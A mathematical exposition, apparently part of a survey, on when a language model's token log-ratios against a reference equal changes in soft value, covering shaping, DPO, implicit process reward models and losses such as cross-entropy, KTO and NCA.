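A token's log-ratio exactly equals the change in soft value only under certain conditions. The policy must be the exact optimum, and the reference must give every response some probability. The objective must not use discounting, and the reference and $\beta$ must stay fixed throughout. Each token must also determine the next prefix. In real training, the policy is almost never the exact optimum, and other conditions often fail too.

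### An exact optimum

As the proof for whole responses showed, a policy $\pi$ falls short of the optimum by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, an identity that *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) also uses. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, break the shortfall down into single decisions. Without discounting, their formula becomes

$$J_x(\pi^*) - J_x(\pi) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

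The sum covers only prefixes that $\pi$ reaches. A policy can therefore come close to the maximum and still have badly wrong log-ratios on text it rarely generates, such as another model's failed solutions. A step scorer often has to score such text.

The log-ratios can also be misleading on the policy's own text. In the A/B example at $\beta = 1$, imagine a policy that has learned the optimal probabilities for the final answer but still picks each method half the time. Its objective is 0.580. The reference scores 0.500 and the optimum 0.620, so this policy has made two thirds of the possible gain. Yet its log-ratio for both A and B is zero, and its totals look quite different from the optimal ones:

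| Response | Total log-ratio reward, optimal policy | Total, half-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| A, right answer | +0.380 | +0.135 |
| A, wrong answer | −0.620 | −0.865 |
| B, right answer | +0.380 | +0.705 |
| B, wrong answer | −0.620 | −0.295 |

The half-trained policy is in fact the exact optimum for a different reward, and the same is true of any policy. Take any $\pi$ that gives every response some probability, and use its own total log-ratio as the outcome reward. The formula for the optimum then gives

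$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right) = \pi(y \mid x).$$

These probabilities already sum to 1, so $Z(x) = 1$ and the optimum is $\pi$ itself. Rafailov and colleagues similarly show that a model's raw output scores are always the optimal soft action values for some reward, but they add that this reward may not be well-behaved. In the example, the reward is 0.57 higher for a right answer by method B than for one by method A, which nobody intended.

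The log-ratios of a half-trained policy therefore show what training has favoured so far. This may include the intended reward, but also longer answers, a particular layout, or random drift. We cannot use the algebra to separate these, because every policy satisfies it for some reward.

It is hard to measure how close real training gets to the optimum, because the optimum is usually unknown. Mu and colleagues built a setting small enough to solve exactly. They reduced three families of simple web tasks to finite graphs, computed the soft-optimal policy, and trained a 2-billion-parameter model on the tasks. They did this under six *harnesses*, which are sets of prompts, tools and control logic around the model. Training cut the mean squared error in the model's action preferences by 69% to 90%. This is encouraging, but the tasks are tiny and the team used exact gradients, which is not possible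 in large-scale training.

Mu and colleagues also found that the trained model's preferences depended heavily on the order of the fields in its input. They reversed that order and left the rewards, the reference policy and the optimal decisions unchanged. The model's top-ranked action changed in 52% of states, and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. Step rewards read from such a model would presumably change with the field order too.

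Some popular training methods have no KL penalty and instead clip the updates, which limits how much a token's probability can change. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the log-ratio reading covers these methods too, because a policy whose probabilities all stay within a small factor of the reference's has a small KL divergence from it. But a small divergence does not make a policy optimal, because many policies are equally close to the reference and only one of them maximises the reward for that amount of divergence. Clipping also usually limits the change from the previous version of the policy, not from the reference, so the total change over many updates can be large. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of near-optimality is hard to test on released models, whose training details are mostly unpublished.

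### A reference that can produce every response

If the reference gives a token zero probability, the token's log-ratio is undefined. Language models give almost every token a nonzero probability, but common sampling settings set some of these probabilities to zero. *Top-p sampling*, for example, keeps the most probable next tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold and discards the rest.

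In the A/B example, a threshold of 0.8 keeps both methods but leaves only the right answer after A and only the wrong one after B, so a right answer after B no longer has a score. The overall success rate is still one half, but at $\beta = 1$ the reward for A rises from 0.245 to 0.380 and the reward for B falls from −0.325 to −0.620.

Sampling this way but taking log-probabilities from the full model mixes two reference policies. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids the problem by defining the optimum relative to the policy that generated the samples. Its proof also shows why coverage matters in training. A perfect fit identifies the optimal policy if the training data give every prefix some weight, but it guarantees nothing for prefixes outside the data.

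### No discounting, one reference and one β

Reinforcement learning often multiplies later rewards by powers of a discount factor $\gamma < 1$. If the objective discounts both rewards and penalties, the log-ratio before the last token becomes $\gamma V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$, and the intermediate values no longer cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = R(x,y) - V^*(s_1) - (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=2}^{T} V^*(s_t).$$

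The last term penalises length. For a 1,000-token response with $\gamma = 0.999$ and values that average 0.5, it subtracts about 0.5, which is half the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer. Weighting the log-ratio of token $t$ by $\gamma^{t-1}$ restores the cancellation, but the sum becomes $\gamma^{T-1}R - V^*(s_1)$, which still favours short answers. Language-model training usually uses no discount, so this condition is the easiest to meet.

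The reference is harder to keep fixed. Some training runs replace it from time to time with the current policy. If each of $K$ rounds reaches its own optimum, every round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $\exp(R/\beta)$, and the result is

$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(K R(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

This is the optimum for a KL weight of $\beta/K$ relative to the original reference $\pi_0$. Comparing the final model with $\pi_0$ and using $\beta$ therefore gives rewards on the wrong scale. Their relative sizes also differ from the intended ones, because relative sizes depend on the KL weight. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) deliberately update the reference to maximise the reward alone, and keep the original to reach the KL-regularised optimum.

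Using the wrong reference adds an error to every token:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{other}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{other}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The second term does not depend on the reward. If the true reference is an instruction-tuned model but only the pretrained model is available, this term contains everything that instruction tuning changed.

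Oh and colleagues measured the effect of using the wrong reference in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They trained an instruction-tuned model by reinforcement learning, sampled 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles, and picked the attempt with the highest average log-ratio. With the true reference, the chosen attempt succeeded on every puzzle. With the pretrained model as the reference, the success rate was only 4.1 percentage points higher than with a random choice. Using the average of the pretrained and final models' weights as the reference recovered about 60% of the difference.

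### Replies from tools and users

An agent that talks to a user or searches the web cannot predict what comes back, so its own tokens no longer fix the next prefix. Let $y_t$ now stand for a whole turn by the model, after which the environment sends a random reply $o_t$, and let $s_{t+1}$ include both. As in maximum causal entropy, the soft action value is then an ordinary average over replies:

$$Q^*(s_t, y_t) = \mathbb{E}_{o_t}\left[V^*(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, y_t\right] \quad \text{for } t < T, \qquad Q^*(s_T, y_T) = R.$$

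At each prefix, the model faces the same problem as before, with $Q^*$ as the reward for each possible turn. The solution therefore has the same form, and the log-ratio is the soft action value minus the soft value:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = Q^*(s_t, y_t) - V^*(s_t), \qquad V^*(s_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\big(Q^*(s_t,y_t)/\beta\big)\right].$$

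The sum over turns changes, however. In deterministic text, $Q^*(s_t, y_t)$ equals $V^*(s_{t+1})$ and cancels against the next turn's value. Here the two differ by however much better or worse the reply was than expected:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = R - V^*(s_1) - \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \underbrace{\Big(V^*(s_{t+1}) - Q^*(s_t, y_t)\Big)}_{\text{luck in reply } t}.$$

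Each luck term averages to zero over the possible replies. Xiong and colleagues derived this decomposition, and Oh and colleagues later derived an equivalent one.

For example, suppose an agent can only ask a user one question and then answer. Half of users reply helpfully, and the reference then has a 0.8 chance of success. The other half reply unhelpfully, and its chance is 0.2. At $\beta = 1$, the soft values after the two replies are 0.865 and 0.295, which average 0.580, so the luck is +0.285 for a helpful reply and −0.285 for an unhelpful one. A right answer earns a total of 0.135 after a helpful reply and 0.705 after an unhelpful one. These totals match those for the half-trained policy above because in both cases nothing has shifted the first event towards the better option.

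The luck-free total gives the agent no credit for a cooperative user, so it is fair for judging the agent's decisions but a poorer guide to which conversation ended well. According to a bound by Xiong and colleagues, the total luck is, with probability at least 0.9, no more than four times the square root of the summed variances of the replies' effects. For ten replies whose effects on the soft value each have a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound is 1.26, which is more than the whole difference between success and failure.

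The problem need not arise with tools. Running the same code in the same state usually gives the same output, so the luck is zero. Xiong and colleagues relied on this to train models that solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter. They left the interpreter's output out of the sum because the model did not write it. One 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.1% to 51.2% on MATH. They warn that the same training would be biased if the replies came from people or other language models. In that case, one would first have to train a network to estimate the values.

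Oh and colleagues also ran their selection test on a task with random outcomes. In FrozenLake, a game on a slippery grid, an intended move succeeds with probability 0.8. Picking attempts by log-ratio again beat picking at random, but it did far worse than a perfect selector, even with the true reference. Oh and colleagues attribute the gap to the game's randomness. This fits the formula, because the score measures how good the chosen moves were, and good moves sometimes slip.

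### Many step rewards, one optimal policy

Even when every assumption holds, the log-ratio is only one of many ways to spread an outcome reward over steps. Some ways of rewarding steps can teach unintended behaviour. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal and added a reward for riding towards it, but no penalty for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles near the start.

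Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gave the standard remedy. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a *potential*, and add its change to the reward at each step:

$$r'(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

This is *potential-based shaping*, written here without a discount. Riding in a circle now earns no extra reward, because the potential returns to its starting value. They proved that this shaping never changes the optimal policy, and that any other kind of added reward can change it in some environment.

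For text, if $\Phi$ is zero for finished responses, the terms it adds to the step rewards sum to $-\Phi(s_1)$ over a response, which is the same for every response to the prompt. This shifts every policy's objective by the same constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same, with or without a KL penalty. *ShiQ* (2025) proves the general result for the KL-regularised case, including a discount. The condition on finished responses matters because a $\Phi$ that gave them different values would change the outcome reward.

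Conversely, for text, any redistribution of a response's total reward among its tokens is potential-based shaping. Suppose two sets of step rewards give every response the same total. The running sum of their differences from the prompt to a given point depends only on the prefix, because a prefix contains the whole history that led to it. This sum is therefore a valid potential.

The optimal policy therefore determines the total reward for a response but not how to divide it among the steps. If the reward comes only at the end, there is nothing to divide, and $R(x,y)$ equals the total log-ratio plus a constant for the prompt. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) states this as a separate result. In ordinary reinforcement learning, multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change the optimal policy, but with a KL penalty the scale matters, and doubling the reward has the same effect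 as halving $\beta$.

The log-ratio rewards result from shaping with $\Phi = V^*$. Counting $R$ as paid with the last token leaves no value afterwards, so the potential is zero for finished responses, as required. Klassen (2016), in a lecture also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, notes that subtracting the optimal value in this way makes the remaining value zero in every state, which would make learning easy. With nothing left to gain or lose later, a chooser can look one step ahead, weigh the immediate reward against the KL penalty for that step, and still act optimally. Its choice at each prefix is

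$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\, \exp\left(\log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}\right) = \pi^*(y_t \mid s_t).$$

Other step rewards with the same optimal policy do not have this property. The table compares four of them in the A/B example at $\beta = 0.1$, where the optimal policy picks A with probability 0.80.

| Step rewards | Reward for A | Reward for B | Total for a right answer | How often a one-step chooser picks A |
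|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the end | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Change in the reference's chance of success | +0.300 | −0.300 | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| Log-ratio | +0.047 | −0.092 | 0.069 | 0.80 |
| Bonus of 1 for B, taken back afterwards | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0.00005 |

In every row, a right answer earns 1 more than a wrong one, so a policy that plans to the end picks A 80% of the time. The one-step chooser picks A that often only when the step reward is the log-ratio. When the reward is the change in the chance of success, it favours A far too strongly. At this low $\beta$, the optimal policy can nearly always reach the right answer after B as well, so avoiding B gains little. The rewards in the last row are absurd as a measure of credit, yet they are valid as shaping because they leave the optimal policy unchanged, which makes that property a weak test of whether step rewards make sense.

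### From rewards to policies and back

Rafailov and colleagues turned these ideas into two results about language models. For a given reference and $\beta$, their Lemma 1 states that step rewards and optimal soft action values correspond one to one. In deterministic text, where steps may now have their own rewards,

$$Q^*(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

A reward function determines a unique set of action values, which can be computed by working backwards from the finished responses, because each soft value follows from the action values after it. Conversely, any set of action values determines the soft values, and subtracting gives the reward, $r(s_t, y_t) = Q^*(s_t, y_t) - V^*(s_{t+1})$. Two different reward functions therefore cannot share the same action values. Working backwards is possible because text never returns to an earlier prefix. Earlier versions of the result, for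 environments that can return to earlier states, needed a discount factor below 1.

Lemma 1 is about action values, which a policy does not fully determine. Adding 5 to the action value of every possible next token leaves the probabilities unchanged, so one policy is compatible with many action values and therefore many step rewards. Mu and colleagues make the broader point that different rewards, references and even environments can share an optimal policy. A policy may prefer an action because it leads to good results or because the reference already preferred it, and only a comparison with the right reference can distinguish the two.

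Theorem 1 concerns training on comparisons. The *Bradley–Terry model* assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, the logistic function, where $z$ is the difference between their total rewards. The theorem states that for every step reward, there is a policy whose log-ratio represents it up to shaping. The proof uses the optimal policy for that step reward. Because the log-ratio and the original reward differ only by shaping, the difference in total reward between two responses to the same prompt is the same under both, and so are the predicted preferences.

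A reward model built from log-ratios can therefore express any preferences over whole responses that fit the Bradley–Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as the ability to learn any dense reward (one given at every step), which is true only up to shaping. If human judges had particular step rewards in mind, comparisons of finished answers would reveal only the totals, and the log-ratios would not necessarily divide those totals among the steps as the judges did.

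### Credit and correctness

Like progress, the log-ratio measures how a step changes the prospects of the reference model's completions, not whether the step is correct. In the A/B example, method B may be valid, but at $\beta = 1$ its reward is $-0.325$.

A false step can receive a much smaller penalty than choosing B. Suppose a response chooses A and then makes a slip that the reference model usually corrects, so its chance of success falls from 0.8 to 0.7. The penalty is 0.075, less than a quarter of the penalty for choosing B. Correcting the slip and returning to a 0.8 chance earns a reward of 0.075. If the reference model rarely corrects the slip and the chance falls to 0.05, the penalty is 0.782. A human labeller would mark the slip as an error in both cases.

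The size of the credit also needs careful interpretation. Nguyen and colleagues prove that two token scores rate all small shifts in next-token probability in the same proportion only if, at each prefix, one score is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The log-ratio and the soft action value meet this condition because they differ only by $V^*(s_t)$, which is constant at a given prefix. The log-ratio and the ordinary probability of success do not, because equal changes in that probability have unequal effects on the soft value.

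Credit and correctness agree more closely where later text cannot undo a mistake, as in a short summary. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on comparisons of whole summaries of Reddit posts and then inspected its token rewards. For a post about a job offer with a $38,000 salary, they changed the summary to give a salary of $250,000 and a management position. The log-ratios changed noticeably at both false details and hardly at all elsewhere. They show two similar examples but did not measure how often this happens.

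## Training the step rewards from outcome labels alone

The relation between token probabilities and soft values requires the soft-optimal policy $\pi^*$, which nobody has. Yuan and colleagues avoid needing it by defining the reward of a response as the log-ratio of a trainable language model to the reference and fitting this reward to outcome labels. They then compute the same log-ratio token by token to get step rewards. Training needs a label only for each finished answer, not for each step. The step rewards are correct only if the fitted reward matches the true one closely enough.

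### A reward model built from two language models

A conventional outcome reward model is a language model with an extra layer that turns its internal state into a number. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) calls this an explicit reward model. An implicit one can start from the same language model and use the same data and loss, and differs only in how it computes the reward:

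$$r_\phi(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The two models are usually identical at the start, so every response has a reward of zero at first. Training then changes $\pi_\phi$ while $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays fixed. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a reward of this form is already a sum of token rewards.

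For their main experiments, Yuan and colleagues took about 33,000 mathematics problems, sampled eight solutions to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and checked the final answers. They trained the same model on the results with $\beta = 0.05$, a value they chose by experiment. Scoring a new solution takes one pass through each model, a subtraction at every token, and a sum over the tokens of each step. (Their printed formula for a step reward adds up two consecutive steps, apparently by mistake. *AgentRM* (2025), which applies the method to agents, gives the single term that the definition implies.)

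This procedure involves no reinforcement learning, and $\pi_\phi$ is a scorer, not the policy to be improved. The loss has no KL penalty, and $\beta$ here only converts log-probabilities into rewards.

### Direct preference optimisation

The log-ratio form comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Before DPO, training a model on human comparisons usually meant fitting a reward model to them and then running reinforcement learning against it. DPO replaces both steps with a single loss.

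The derivation starts from the earlier formula for the reward, $R(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The obstacle is $Z(x)$, which is expensive even to estimate. But comparisons depend only on differences in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ is $\sigma\big(R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-)\big)$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it:

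$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with a trainable $\pi_\phi$ and maximising the probability of the observed preferences gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\right].$$

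Its gradient shows what one training step does:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^-) - r_\phi(x,y^+)\big)\, \big(\nabla \log \pi_\phi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\phi(y^- \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Each gradient step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The weight on the step is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair badly wrong and close to 0 when it ranks the pair clearly right, so training concentrates on the model's mistakes. The 2023 paper reports that a version without this weighting can cause the language model to degenerate.

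Dropping the constant doesn't matter for this purpose, because rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, of these rewards, the log-ratio represents the one for which $\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp(r(x,y)/\beta) = 1$.

Yuan and colleagues apply DPO to mathematics by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one to the same problem. Problems that the language model always solves or always fails provide no pairs. The labels also don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. If a correct solution had a true reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0, the correct solution would be preferred with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, but in the training pairs it is always preferred. The loss therefore keeps falling as the gap in reward grows past 1, and the final gap depends on when training stops.

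### One label for each response

In 2024 Rafailov and colleagues had shown that DPO implicitly fits token-level values. Yuan and colleagues observe that the argument does not depend on comparisons and works for any loss on the log-ratio. Their main alternative is cross-entropy, the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier. With $R$ equal to 1 or 0, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[R \log \sigma(r_\phi) + (1-R) \log\big(1 - \sigma(r_\phi)\big)\Big].$$

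The preprint omits the minus sign. $\sigma(r_\phi)$ is the predicted probability that the response is correct, which is 0.5 for every response before training. Cross-entropy can use a single response per problem, or several that are all right or all wrong.

The two losses are related. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, proved that for a correct and an incorrect response, the sum of their cross-entropy losses is always greater than the DPO loss for the pair. The proof takes one line. Write $a = r_\phi(x,y^+)$ and $b = -r_\phi(x,y^-)$. Then

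$$(1 + e^{-a})(1 + e^{-b}) = 1 + e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-a} + e^{-b} > 1 + e^{-(a+b)},$$

and the logarithms of the two sides are the two losses. Pushing the cross-entropy down therefore also limits the DPO loss. But cross-entropy asks for something extra: a correct response must have a high reward in absolute terms, not just a higher one than an incorrect response.

### The token scores as soft values

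Adding up the token rewards so far gives a *learned value* for each prefix:

$$q_\phi(s_{t+1}) = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid s_i)}.$$

The central theoretical result in Yuan and colleagues' paper, Proposition 3.1, states that

$$q_\phi(s_{t+1}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big) \mid s_{t+1}\right].$$

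The right side is the formula for the soft value, with the learned reward $r_\phi$ in place of the true reward $R$. Yuan and colleagues prove the proposition by induction, working back from the last token, but there is a more direct proof. Split a response into a prefix $s$ and a completion $c$, and write $\pi(s \mid x)$ for the probability of the response tokens in the prefix. Since $\exp(r_\phi/\beta)$ is just the ratio of the two models' probabilities, its average over the reference's completions is

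$$\sum_{c} \pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid s)\, \frac{\pi_\phi(s \mid x)\, \pi_\phi(c \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid s)} = \frac{\pi_\phi(s \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x)} \sum_{c} \pi_\phi(c \mid s) = \frac{\pi_\phi(s \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x)}.$$

The reference's probabilities sum to one, so the first expression is an average. The probabilities under $\pi_\phi$ also sum to one, so the sum at the end drops out. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $\beta$ gives $q_\phi(s)$.

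Yuan and colleagues describe $q_\phi$ as an exact expectation of the outcome reward, but it is the logarithm of an average of exponentials, so "soft value" is more accurate. More importantly, the proof doesn't use the labels, so the proposition holds for every $\pi_\phi$, including an untrained one, for which both sides are zero. Fine-tuning $\pi_\phi$ on sonnets would make $q_\phi$ the exact soft value of a reward for resembling those sonnets. This is the earlier observation that every policy is optimal for some reward, applied to each prefix.

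We need a further assumption to conclude anything about correctness. Suppose the learned reward matches the true one up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, so that $r_\phi(x,y) = R(x,y) - c(x)$ for every response. The proposition then gives $q_\phi(s) = V^*(s) - c(x)$. At the bare prompt, $q_\phi$ is an empty sum and therefore zero, so $c(x) = V^*(s_1) = \beta \log Z(x)$. It follows that $\pi_\phi = \pi^*$, and each token reward equals the change in the true soft value.

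Yuan and colleagues provide a way to check this condition, although they present it as a different finding. Because $\pi_\phi$ is a language model, it can also solve problems. At $\beta = 0.05$, the true $\pi^*$ would solve nearly every problem that the reference solves even 1% of the time. The actual models, tested on 500 MATH problems, did far worse:

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the starting model | 45.2 |
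| After training with DPO | 25.8 |
| After training with cross-entropy | 28.6 |
| After training with NCA | 35.6 |
| After training with KTO | 46.6 |

NCA and KTO are two other losses, described below. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model's ability to judge solutions may trade off against its ability to write them. No such trade-off could exist at the exact optimum, because the same probabilities are used both to judge solutions and to write them. Three of the four trained models moved away from $\pi^*$ in their ability to solve problems, and the fourth barely improved.

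The DPO-trained model also scores its own answers too highly. Its average log-ratio on text it samples itself is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so its answers get a favourable score on average even though most of them are wrong. The token scores therefore can't be the exact soft values of correctness. They may still be informative on ordinary solutions by other models, since training could get those roughly right while raising the probability of strange text that was never in the data.

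### A ceiling on the reward for correct answers

The zero at the bare prompt has another consequence. By Proposition 3.1 it means that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big) \mid x\right] = 1.$$

Rewards can't all be high, because $\pi_\phi$ has only a total probability of 1 to distribute. Let $p$ be the reference's chance of success on the prompt. Averaging over the correct responses that the reference writes,

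$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[r_\phi \mid \text{correct}\right] \le \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\Big|\, \text{correct}\right] = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(\text{correct} \mid x)}{p} \le \beta \log \frac{1}{p}.$$

The first step follows from Jensen's inequality, since an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. The last step holds because no probability exceeds 1. The average reward therefore has an upper bound, and so does the success probability that cross-entropy training can predict for a typical correct answer.

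| Reference's chance of success $p$ | Ceiling at $\beta = 0.05$ | Predicted success there | Ceiling at $\beta = 1$ | Predicted success there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.501 | 0.105 | 0.526 |
| 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.509 | 0.693 | 0.667 |
| 0.1 | 0.115 | 0.529 | 2.303 | 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 0.230 | 0.557 | 4.605 | 0.990 |

At the $\beta$ that Yuan and colleagues used, a perfect reward model would assign a typical correct answer to a medium-difficulty problem a 51% chance of being correct. For that figure to reach 90%, the reference's chance of success would have to be about 1 in $10^{19}$. Wrong answers have no matching floor, because $\pi_\phi$ can make them arbitrarily improbable.

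A good model can also produce this low figure. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) calculates the log-ratios of the exact optimum for 0/1 rewards and a small KL weight. They approach $\log(1/p)$, their ceiling, on correct responses and $-(1/\beta - \log(1/p))$ on wrong ones. With $\beta = 0.05$ and $p = 0.5$, the rewards, which are $\beta$ times the log-ratios, are +0.035 and −0.965. They differ by 1, as they should, but cross-entropy with labels of 1 and 0 pushes the reward on correct responses up towards values that it cannot reach on average.

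On its training data, a model can exceed the ceiling in practice. Suppose the reference gives each token of a 400-token solution an average log-probability of −0.25, so the whole solution has probability $e^{-100}$. To predict a 90% chance of success at $\beta = 0.05$, the model must multiply this probability by $9^{20}$, or about $e^{44}$, which raises it to only $e^{-56}$. The model could do this for all eight solutions in the training set and use almost none of its total probability. But the ceiling still applies to the average over all correct answers from the reference, so the model can exceed it only on those solutions and others like them, not on correct answers in general.

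If another model $\nu$ writes the correct answers, the ceiling becomes $\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, by the earlier formula for the average log-ratio under any policy. Answers in a style that the reference rarely produces can therefore have much higher rewards than the reference's own correct answers, and the difference may have nothing to do with correctness.

### Supplying the missing constant

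Pairwise losses avoid the ceiling because they depend only on the difference between two rewards, which $\pi_\phi$ can widen without limit by lowering the wrong answer's reward. With $\beta = 0.05$ and $p = 0.5$ again, if every correct answer has a reward 2.197 above every wrong one, normalisation fixes the two rewards at +0.035 and −2.163.

| Way of reading the rewards | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Loss for one of each |
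|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy: predicted success | 0.509 | 0.103 | 0.785 |
| Cross-entropy after adding 1.064 to both rewards | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.575 |
| DPO: probability that the correct answer wins | 0.900 | — | 0.105 |

The model is the same in every row and always ranks the answers correctly. Only the cross-entropy loss without the added constant scores it on correct answers almost as if it were guessing.

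In the second row, Jung and colleagues' remedy subtracts a shift $\delta$ from every reward before computing the cross-entropy. The shift cancels in the DPO loss, and they prove that the gap between the cross-entropy and DPO losses is smallest when $\delta$ lies halfway between the two rewards. With unpaired data, they use a running average of the midpoint between the mean reward for good responses and the mean for bad ones. They tested this on two preference datasets with models of 1.6 and 7 billion parameters. Plain cross-entropy did worse than DPO, but adding the shift improved the results substantially in every case and beat DPO in two. The tests compared responses generated by the trained models, not their step scores.

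No single shift is exactly right for every prompt, because the missing constant, $\beta \log Z(x)$, depends on the prompt's difficulty. For 0/1 rewards, the formula in *Beyond Normalization* (2026) implies that this constant equals the reference model's success rate plus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)$. At $\beta = 1$, it is 0.93 for a problem that the reference model solves 90% of the time and 0.16 for one that it solves 10% of the time. A single shift is a reasonable approximation at $\beta = 0.05$, where the two constants differ by only 0.11.

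*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) handles the constant by comparing each log-ratio with a reference point $z_0$. It gives a good response the value $\sigma\big(\beta(\log\text{-ratio} - z_0)\big)$ and reverses the sign inside the brackets for a bad one. Training maximises these values, so examples with extreme rewards have almost no influence. This protects against wrong labels but can also make the model ignore difficult examples.

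In theory, $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference, which is also the average log-ratio on the model's own responses. If the model wrote only correct answers, their average log-ratio would equal $z_0$ and their value would be near one half. An exact $z_0$ therefore raises the log-ratio that correct answers need to reach a given value, instead of supplying the missing constant. In practice, Ethayarajh and colleagues use a rough estimate, made by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch. Removing $z_0$ lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 53.5% to 49.5%.

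Noise contrastive alignment, or NCA, includes the constant in its target. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, set up a guessing game: a response comes from either $\pi^*$ or the reference with equal probability, and the model must say which. The best possible answer is $\sigma$ of the log-ratio between them, whose value already contains $-\log Z(x)$. For one correct and one incorrect response, the version of the loss for comparisons is

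$$-\log \sigma(r_\phi^+) - \tfrac{1}{2} \log \sigma(-r_\phi^+) - \tfrac{1}{2} \log \sigma(-r_\phi^-).$$

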